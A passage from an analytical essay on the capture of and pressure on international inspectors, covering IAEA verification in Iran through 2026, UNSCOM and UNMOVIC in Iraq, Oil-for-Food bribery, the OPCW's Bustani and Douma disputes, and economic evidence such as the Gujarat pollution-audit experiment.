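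The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. It resumed them in June, but only at Bushehr. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what to do with the enriched uranium, for example diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. These details come from a condensed Persian text, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), of the IAEA's November 2026 report.

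The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The IAEA's statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but the Board had deferred this step three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Western governments behind the resolution described the delay as patience, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The delay gave Iran almost 15 months to cooperate, but two wars had changed the dispute by the time the Board acted on its finding.

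Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. Council action is unlikely this time, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted material. The IAEA counts 22 declared facilities in Iran, of which the June 2025 attacks left 13 unaffected. Since the February 2026 attacks, inspectors have been able to check only the three at Bushehr, or about 14% of the 22. Bushehr's working reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors are checking none of the uranium enriched to 60%.

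### What the 440.9 kg figure means

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. News reports often say that Iran has this amount now. The agency based its estimate on its own earlier inspections, the plants' past operating records and information that Iran had supplied up to 12 June. It had verified 432.9 kg and estimated that recent production had added the other 8 kg.

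By the IAEA's yardstick, the 2025 stock was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further:

25 kg of uranium-235 ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kg of 60% uranium per bomb

440.9 kg ÷ 41.7 kg = 10.6

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of the 60% uranium exists today. The bombing may have destroyed some, and Iran may have moved it or enriched it further. The IAEA has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. The agency is supposed to check material like the 60% uranium every month, according to The Insider (2026), but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months.

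The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In February 2026 its analysts told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60%. The traffic could have been guards at work or Iran moving containers, and the images could not show which. Grossi told the Security Council in October that such monitoring could not replace access, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026).

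The return of inspectors would not by itself restore continuity of knowledge. Suppose they found 400 kg and Iran said the rest was under rubble. The missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly enough for one bomb. Inspectors might have to accept Iran's explanation or dig for years.

Inspectors have a reliable starting figure for Iran's uranium but not for its centrifuges. They have had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and do not know how many machines Iran has made. The Allied inspectors in Germany had the same difficulty with rifles after 1919.

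Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had been applying the 1992 rule on early design information, the IAEA would have learned about the plant when Iran decided to build it.

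### Iran's case against the inspectors

Iran says that the IAEA has helped the countries that bombed it. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iranian officials blame the agency for giving Israel a justification, because the bombing began the day after the Board's vote. They also say that inspection data could guide further attacks. In a November 2026 note published by the state broadcaster IRIB (2026), Iran's mission in Vienna argued that the United States would inevitably learn whatever inspectors found, since it sits on the Board. By then the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

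Grossi told reporters in October 2025 that he "vigorously" rejected the charge of helping the attackers and that nobody could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (The National, 2025). He has also said that the agency's reports contain technical facts, not political judgements. After the reward offer, he assured Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

The timing of the Board's vote does not show that the IAEA was working for Israel. Member governments cast the votes, and a large military operation takes far longer than a day to prepare. Parts of the investigation did draw on Israeli information. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel's prime minister publicly identified another suspicious site in the city. But IAEA inspectors took their own swipe samples at that site the next year and found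 particles of processed uranium. If the agency refused tips from Iran's enemies, it would return to the habits that helped Iraq hide its nuclear program.

Iran has better grounds to worry about confidentiality. Reporters saw the restricted November report on the day the IAEA circulated it. That report gave uranium totals but not locations, which a full answer to the IAEA's questions would have to include. Iranian media have gone further and accused the IAEA of leaking secrets to Israel. Mehr News Agency (2026) repeated this accusation, without giving evidence, in an article on Grossi's June statement to the Board.

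Iran bases its legal argument on the lack of wartime provisions in its safeguards agreement. Its mission also points out that the IAEA itself withdrew inspectors because of the danger. Iran promises to resume full safeguards when conditions allow, but says that talks on inspections cannot proceed under American threats, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Its ambassador claims a legal right to suspend safeguards and says that Iran has not used it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, although Iran passed a law in 2025 suspending cooperation.

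The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. It has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered a gradual return. According to the Western governments on the Board, it also says that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out of the damaged plants.

Danger to inspectors explains only part of Iran's refusal. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr site in June 2026, even though it had told the IAEA of attacks there in March and April. It kept them out of the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 strikes had not touched. The IAEA also offered to start with the Isfahan plant's design, which inspectors could examine in Tehran without visiting a bombed site, but Iran did not agree.

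The danger that inspections could reveal targets is harder to dismiss. It is an extreme case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the information the IAEA most needs, the location of the uranium, is also what an attacker would most like to learn. Iran would need some assurance that disclosing the location would not lead to another strike. The IAEA has no power to give that assurance, and better cameras or more sensitive swipe tests would not help.

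### How much of this was decay?

In Iran, verification has weakened mostly through open refusal. Iran announced in 2021 which verification measures it was stopping, removed the cameras in view of the IAEA, and has explained its current refusal in letters and speeches. The IAEA reported each loss to its members. Nobody repeated the mistake governments made with Iraq before 1991, when they took an absence of findings as proof of compliance.

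But decay does describe part of the period from 2021 to 2025. Inspectors still arrived almost daily, which could make the inspections look strong to outsiders. But their knowledge of Iran's centrifuges was going out of date, and from 2023 they worked without some of their most experienced colleagues. More efficient centrifuges made these losses more serious, since Iran would need fewer uncounted machines for a secret plant. Iran chose to create the gap in inspectors' knowledge in 2021, but it then widened every month without any further decision.

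The 2023 withdrawals also resemble an attempt at capture, because an inspected government was influencing who inspected it. There is no good evidence that the remaining inspectors were captured. They kept reporting unwelcome facts, and the Board based its finding of non-compliance on the critical assessment Grossi sent it in May 2025.

The repairs made after Iraq mostly worked technically. Swipe samples exposed activity that Iran had not declared, and satellite images showed movement near the stored uranium. The parts that failed were those that Iran could switch off. On 12 November 2026, The Insider reported, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose its supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the NPT. A state can leave on three months' notice. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would lapse, and the IAEA would lose its legal right under that agreement to ask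 for access.

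## Pressure on UN and chemical weapons inspectors, 1991 to 2026

Iraq complained in the 1990s, as Iran does now, that inspectors help its enemies. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Official Seeks Better Cooperation* reported that Iraqi officials were already accusing UN inspectors of spying for the United States in October 1991. Just over seven years later, American officials confirmed part of the accusation.

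### Inspectors on loan

The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and kept paying them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. Even UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, as he says in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

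UNSCOM had no regular budget. Until 1996 it relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations, especially from Washington, according to Global Policy Forum. Governments also lent it equipment and transport. In 1996 Iraq agreed to sell oil under UN control, and 0.8% of the revenue then went to UNSCOM.

Borrowing staff had advantages. The first team was in Iraq within two months of UNSCOM's creation, and many governments sent their best people. Most of those involved expected the job to take about a year, but it took far longer, and governments gradually offered less experienced staff. New inspectors then had to spend much of their time learning about sites that their predecessors already knew.

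An inspector on loan from his government still depends on it for his salary and his next job. He won't necessarily do what it wants, but Iraq couldn't know whether he would.

### What intelligence agencies did

UNSCOM was allowed to use intelligence from governments. UN resolutions explicitly called on them to provide it, the Arms Control Association notes, and more than 30 did so, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, part of a 2004 US Senate report, describes a routine exchange of information about suspected weapons sites. Without this intelligence, inspectors would have been as poorly informed as the IAEA was before 1991.

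The trouble came from intelligence that the United States gained by working with UNSCOM. In January 1999 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted Iraqi communications while helping UNSCOM, passed the parts about weapons to UNSCOM's leaders, and kept the rest for itself. American officials admitted this but blamed Iraq, saying that the organisations that hid its weapons also guarded its regime. That may be why the intercepts contained other secrets, but it doesn't show that the United States was entitled to keep them.

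Coe and Vaynman accept that the CIA penetrated the UN teams, but the evidence for when this began and how far it went is weaker. In March 1999 the Post reported that American agencies had used the teams to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, the newspaper cited government employees and documents describing the classified operation. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, said that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992.

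Iraq's broadest charge was that UNSCOM cared more about collecting intelligence than about disarmament. This is hard to believe, since UNSCOM supervised the destruction of many chemical weapons and pressured Iraq into revealing parts of its biological programme.

Iraq had been hiding weapons programmes and obstructing inspectors from the start, so it would probably have resisted inspections even without the spying. But suspicion of spying gave it a better excuse, and for a time it banned American inspectors. In late 1996 UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq concealed its weapons, partly with U-2 spy planes. The Washington Institute traces a series of crises from that investigation to December 1998, when UNSCOM withdrew and the bombing of Iraq began.

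The newspaper reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return, but they cannot have ended the inspections, because they came a month after the inspections stopped. Iraq refused to take UNSCOM back, and no UN weapons inspectors worked there under the Security Council's mandate for almost four years. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq worked on banned missiles during this gap, after years in which monitoring had stopped such work.

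### UNMOVIC's remedies and their cost

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its staff were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) allowed it to use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval.

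| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspectors | Mostly their governments | The UN |
| Funding | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then oil revenue from 1996 | Oil revenue |
| Training before deployment | Three days, for chief inspectors only | Several weeks, for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |

Iraq paid for its own inspection with oil revenue, but the UN held the money in its own account, so Iraq could not cut the budget after an unwelcome report.

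Blix also recruited more widely. His team of 270 came from 44 countries and included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons, according to the Mail & Guardian. UNMOVIC also trained a reserve of inspectors who could join at short notice, and this roster had 220 people in October 2002.

The new contracts contributed to a loss of experienced staff, although the long break in inspections caused some of this loss. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000. UNMOVIC's review says that it kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, while the Mail & Guardian reports that UNSCOM veterans made up a quarter of the new team. The figures measure different things, but both imply that most of UNMOVIC's staff were new.

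UNMOVIC also had trouble staffing every job. It separated the people who ran inspections from those who analysed the results, and planned to rotate staff between the two groups. In practice, both competed for the same few experts.

American officials had another objection. The US Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC* predicted that less American, British and European influence would make UNMOVIC more acceptable abroad but less effective, and said the United States was unwilling to share intelligence with an "untrustworthy organization". The government later became more helpful. In a letter released by the Department, an American official accepted UNMOVIC's UN character but offered more American staff on secondment, a practice UNMOVIC was meant to end. In autumn 2002 the United States set up a group of 12 to 18 intelligence staff to support the inspections.

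UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the Americans who searched after the invasion. This is only weak evidence of skill, because incompetent inspectors would also have found nothing. UNMOVIC's work on missiles is better evidence, because it established that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 exceeded the 150 km range limit and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The remedies reduced UNMOVIC's expertise, but there is no sign that they made it miss anything important.

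During the gap in inspections, an UNMOVIC spokesman told RFE/RL that changes in technology had made most of UNSCOM's monitoring equipment obsolete.

### The oil inspector at Mina al-Bakr

The best-documented bribe involved an inspector who checked oil rather than weapons. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil only under supervision, and the Dutch company Saybolt measured what tankers loaded. A UN-appointed inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, later examined how Iraq had cheated.

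In 2001 the tanker Essex twice loaded 1.8 million barrels of oil with UN approval at Mina al-Bakr, an offshore terminal. Each time it then took on more than 200,000 extra barrels. Iraq earned nearly €9.4 million from the extra oil. The terminal had no meters, so Saybolt's inspectors were the only check on the quantities.

The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Report on Programme Manipulation* (2005) found that Iraq had bribed Saybolt's team leader there, Armando Carlos Oliveira. He received $86,119 in September 2001 and $19,700 in March 2002, a total of $105,819. He earned $79,200 a year, according to Probe International (2005), so the bribes were worth about 16 months' salary. US Senate investigators alleged that Iraq paid him another $100,000 in cash, but they could not account for the money.

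The inquiry relied on Iraqi officials' statements, letters and bank records. Oliveira denied taking bribes or knowing about the extra oil at the time. Figures on the loading forms resembled his handwriting, but the inquiry did not consider the resemblance conclusive. When it reported in October 2005, no one had been charged over the Essex.

The Essex's captain exposed the scheme by sending a UN official a letter and duplicate shipping documents, which the official received on 9 October 2001. Saybolt then investigated itself and cleared Oliveira, relying largely on his own statements. A UN lawyer warned that the UN had to investigate the matter, including Saybolt's actions, but the UN's Oil-for-Food office instead adopted the company's findings.

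Iraq's oil minister told the inquiry that Saybolt's managers did not know about the arrangement. Saybolt later suspended Oliveira, who resigned, and began sealing ships before they left. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the company said that there had been very few irregularities and that its monitoring equipment was often defective or missing. The claim about equipment is believable, but it is also a reason to doubt that irregularities were so few, because inspectors without working equipment could have missed some.

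### Other bribes and offers

The contract to inspect the oil attracted corruption before inspections began. In June 1996 one bidder, SGS, received a fax suggesting it pay $150,000 to $200,000 to win the contract, according to a press report reproduced by Human Rights Voices (2005). The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Third Interim Report* (2005) found that Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, had taken part in soliciting the bribe. Volcker's committee had already concluded that the UN gave the contract to another bidder, Saybolt, for political reasons that overrode its own rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*.

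The same interim report found that Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, had profited from oil that Iraq allocated at his request. Earlier that year the panel had questioned $160,000 in cash that he said came from an aunt. Sevan was also the official who waited almost two weeks to tell the Security Council's sanctions committee about the Essex, so that Iraq could answer first. The inquiry did not link this delay to any payment.

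Iraq also set aside $15 million to influence the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but investigators found no evidence that he received any of it or knew about the plan, according to L'Express' *Iraq set aside $ 15 m to bribe then UN leader Boutros-Ghali* (2005).

None of these findings concerned a weapons inspector. The nearest case is that of Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish head of UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997. He said that Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's senior ministers, had offered him "a couple of million" for a favourable report. Harris (2005), in *Saddam's $2m offer to WMD inspector*, put the sum at $2 million. Ekéus says he refused the offer and later reported it to Volcker's inquiry. Fox News reported that he also described offers to other UN officials.

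Aziz wrote from prison that he had never recommended giving Ekéus money or oil, according to The Independent. The alleged offer fits what Iraq did elsewhere, and Ekéus had little to gain by inventing it in 2005. But the public evidence is still Ekéus's account against Aziz's, and if Iraq did make the offer, it failed.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a permanent body in The Hague that has checked compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors are its own employees, which avoids UNSCOM's main weakness. But its member states choose the director-general, and they voted to remove the one in office in 2002.

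José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first head. In 2000 members unanimously re-elected him for a term lasting until 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanaging money, demoralising staff and taking ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention. Iraq's membership, he argued, would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and weakened the American case for war.

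On 22 April 2002, members voted to dismiss him by 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the votes of about a third of the membership were enough. In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It held that the reasons given were too vague, and that letting members remove the head of such an organisation at will would threaten the organisation's independence. It awarded him €50,000 for moral injury, plus compensation for lost pay.

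The tribunal did not decide why the United States wanted Bustani removed. His account is plausible, given that the invasion of Iraq began 11 months after his removal. But the American complaints about his management could also have been sincere, even if he was an obstacle to war.

The ruling also came too late to protect the OPCW, which already had a new director-general. Findlay (2020) argues in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* that the head of a verification body can greatly strengthen or weaken its independence. Any later director-general would have known that a powerful member could end their career and that the organisation would only have to pay damages.

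### Seven years and out

The OPCW generally limits its professional staff to about seven years' service. This stops governments from treating posts as permanently theirs and inspectors from spending decades with the same officials and factories. For a similar reason, American regulators limit how long an inspector stays at one nuclear plant.

A seven-year limit like the OPCW's might have helped the IAEA, where long-serving staff taught newcomers not to look for undeclared material. But it also removes experienced inspectors. If every inspector stays seven years and arrivals are evenly spread, one in seven leaves each year, and the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. Nobody on the staff would remember first-hand an investigation from eight years earlier. The OPCW has therefore made exceptions, for example by rehiring former inspectors.

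The limit may also create a new dependence on future employers. An inspector in his sixth year needs another job, perhaps with his own government or a chemical company, and may not want to offend either. This risk is theoretical and does not show that any finding has changed.

The supply of replacements is probably shrinking as well. UNMOVIC struggled to find chemical process engineers, munitions specialists and missile engineers with the right background. It noted that few people, from very few states, had made chemical or biological weapons in bulk. The Soviet Union said it had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1987, and the United States stopped in 1990, so someone who was 30 when US production ended is now about 66.

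Training could replace some of this experience, but the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007 and its roster of trained inspectors was lost. The OPCW's inspectors have also had less contact with real weapons since the last declared stockpiles were destroyed in 2023. These dates suggest a decline, but a count of qualified inspectors would be better evidence.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

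Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to request challenge inspections since 1997, but none had done so by May 2018, according to Sloane and Anderson (2018) in *The Politics of Weapons Inspections*.

Sloane and Anderson blame the rules, under which the OPCW's own staff cannot request a challenge inspection, its Executive Council can block one by a three-quarters majority, and the accused state can still refuse entry. But the voting rule favours the accuser, because blocking an inspection takes 31 of the council's 41 votes, and the council has only 12 hours to decide. Findlay contrasts this "red-light" procedure with the nuclear test-ban treaty, under which an inspection would need a vote in favour to go ahead. The convention also gives the accused state no right to refuse entry, although nobody can force it to let inspectors in.

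Political risk is a better explanation. As with the IAEA's special inspections, a request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may also have to reveal intelligence. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which may be long enough to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may face a retaliatory request.

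This is not capture of the inspectors, who have no say in the matter. Governments simply prefer not to use the tool.

### Syria and the Douma dispute

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Reports of attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission with Syria's agreement. That September the mission confirmed repeated chemical attacks. Witnesses linked the attacks to helicopters, which only the government had.

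Stewart, then at an American national laboratory, argues in *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation* that Syria, Russia and Iran responded with one of the most comprehensive disinformation campaigns to date. Their officials and news outlets spread conflicting stories, fraudulent videos and claims that child actors had played the victims. She thinks the confusion gave other governments an excuse to do nothing, though she concedes that Russia's veto in the Security Council might have protected Syria anyway. OPCW members did impose a mild penalty in April 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights.

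Russia also tried to hack into the OPCW, according to the Dutch government. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters. Russia denied that they were spying. At the time, the OPCW was working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type that members later added to the convention's list of controlled chemicals.

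The hardest case is Douma, a town near Damascus where an attack on 7 April 2018 killed dozens of people. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how it got there:

- Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote an internal assessment of two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought it more probable that people had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.
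- A second inspector objected that managers had removed doubts from an early draft, including toxicologists' doubts that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms.

Their documents leaked in 2019. Syria and Russia said the documents proved the attack was staged, and some critics accused the OPCW of yielding to Western governments.

In February 2020 the director-general, Fernando Arias, published the findings of an inquiry into the leaks. It found that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis was done. Arias said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson objected that he had inspected the cylinders in Douma himself. The inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality, so it could not settle whether his engineering analysis was right.

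A separate OPCW team took up that question. Members had voted in 2018 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team commissioned outside experts, and examined and rejected the possibility that someone had staged the scene. In its January 2023 report on Douma, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people.

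This is a much better reply than the 2020 inquiry, and it makes the official account considerably more likely than the claim that the attack was staged. But the OPCW was still judging its own earlier work. It could have answered the dissenters sooner by asking outside scientists to review their objections in 2019. Stewart's essay has a similar weakness, because it cites an article on the leaked documents as an example of disinformation without discussing the inspectors' objections. An inspectorate under outside attack has a strong incentive to treat internal disagreement as part of that attack.

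### How strong is the evidence of capture?

| Claim | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United States used its help to UNSCOM to gather intelligence for itself | Proven | American officials admitted it |
| Iraq bribed an oil inspector | Well supported | Bank records and Iraqi officials' statements, though he denied it |
| OPCW members unlawfully removed its head | Proven | Tribunal ruling |
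| The United States wanted Bustani out because of Iraq | Plausible | The timing fits, but the tribunal did not decide the motive |
| Iraq tried to bribe Ekéus | Plausible | His own account, which Aziz disputed |
| UNSCOM was mainly a spying operation | Alleged | Hard to reconcile with the weapons it destroyed |
| Western governments dictated the Douma findings | Alleged | The leaks show disagreement, not outside orders |

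In the proven cases, more of the pressure came from sponsoring governments than from inspected ones. That may partly reflect who keeps records and whose officials talk to reporters. UN contracts dealt with sponsors' influence over individual inspectors but could not stop governments from removing the person in charge. Internal controls also did not uncover the two clearest abuses of inspection itself. Journalists revealed what the United States had kept from UNSCOM, and a ship's captain reported the Essex case.

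## What studies of auditors and regulators show about capture

The cases in Iraq and The Hague prove that governments can compromise an inspectorate, but not how often they do or which remedy works best. The world has had few arms inspectorates, each with different rules, and no government has let researchers assign weapons inspectors at random. Domestic regulators inspect factories, restaurants and power stations thousands of times a year, so economists can compare how their inspectors behave, and in one case they ran an experiment.

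### Theories of capture

The American political scientist Marver Bernstein described capture as a kind of ageing in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. In his account, a scandal leads to a new agency, which starts with public support and keen staff. The public then loses interest, while the agency deals daily with the companies it regulates. By old age it mostly protects them. Allied inspection in Germany partly fits this pattern. The sponsoring governments lost interest within eight years, but the inspectors kept finding violations until the end. Bernstein was describing American commissions, and agencies elsewhere need not go through the same stages.

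In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that a regulator can be captured from the start, because an industry may want to be regulated, for example to keep out competitors. Suppose a rule is worth $1 million to each of ten firms and costs ten million customers $1 each. The firms will lobby hard for it, but few customers will read about it. The governments that wrote the IAEA's model agreement had a similar advantage, since they were designing inspections of themselves.

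Neither theory says what it would take to keep an inspector honest. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked this out in a 1991 model. A government deals with a firm whose true costs it does not know, and a supervisor sometimes finds proof of them. He can hide the proof but cannot invent it. If he reports it, the firm loses R, so it will pay up to R for his silence. Secret payments are awkward to make and to spend, so each dollar the firm pays is worth only k dollars to him, where k is less than one. In simplified form, the government can keep him honest with a reward w for reporting if

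w ≥ kR

Iraq could have outbid almost any reward for honesty offered to the oil inspector at Mina al-Bakr, because the bribes that the UN inquiry traced to him came to little more than 1% of what Iraq earned from the extra oil. The alternatives are to make bribes harder to pay, which lowers k, or to reduce what the firm loses when the truth comes out, which lowers R. Sending a second inspector also helps, because the firm then has to bribe two people.

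*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused it. Critics often infer capture from a lenient decision alone, which is less evidence than this standard requires. The oil inspector's case meets the standard fairly well. The IAEA's old reluctance to look for undeclared material is a weaker case, because that reluctance owed much to habit.

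### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants had to hire a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. The firm's auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one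 at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during the audit years 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers and the board changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
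3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

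| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Violations missing from the audits | 65% | 14% |

(The last row is the second divided by the first, using unrounded figures. It is approximate because the two sets of measurements took place on different days.)

Auditors under the old system tended to lie by reporting readings just below the pollution limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors probably chose these readings because suspiciously low ones would have attracted more attention.

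In terms of the earlier formula, the chance that an auditor both found and reported a violation rose from about 0.35 to 0.86. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of possible sites and the same auditor, who either always reports violations or never does, makes every visit. The yearly chance of a report would then rise from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 with no extra visits.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. Their behaviour depended on who had hired them and who might check their work, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest people.

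About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall gap. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

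The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, where an honest report was likely to lead to a serious penalty. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's power to be cut off in more than 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

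The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped on their own. Auditors whom the colleges had recently back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could simply keep the money. The three-year limit was apparently not enough by itself either, since audits were mostly false even with it in force.

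The trial lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. The board approved changes in 2012, and its revised scheme is dated January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the research. The update lag was therefore about six years, counting from 2009, when everyone involved already agreed that the audits were unreliable. The new rules require random assignment and double-checking, which J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* lists among the measures the experiment tested.

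### What inspectors miss when they return

Repeated visits by the same inspector can weaken inspections even without bribery. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After accounting for some inspectors being stricter than others, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit. They think inspectors probably pay closer attention the first time they see a place.

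If inspectors miss violations through inattention, a better checklist may help as much as a new inspector. Florida gave its inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, which used inspections from 2003 to 2009, found that inspectors with the devices detected 11% more violations.

Factory audits show a similar effect on a larger scale. Western brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Some were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004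 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time, so differences between good and bad factories could not explain the results.

Auditors reported fewer violations when:

- someone on the team had audited the factory before
- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was male
- the supplier was paying instead of the brand.

This study is weaker than the Gujarat experiment in that nobody went back to measure actual conditions, so a shorter list could mean that a factory had improved. Short and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting for the number of audits a factory had already had, but the company did not choose its returning auditors at random.

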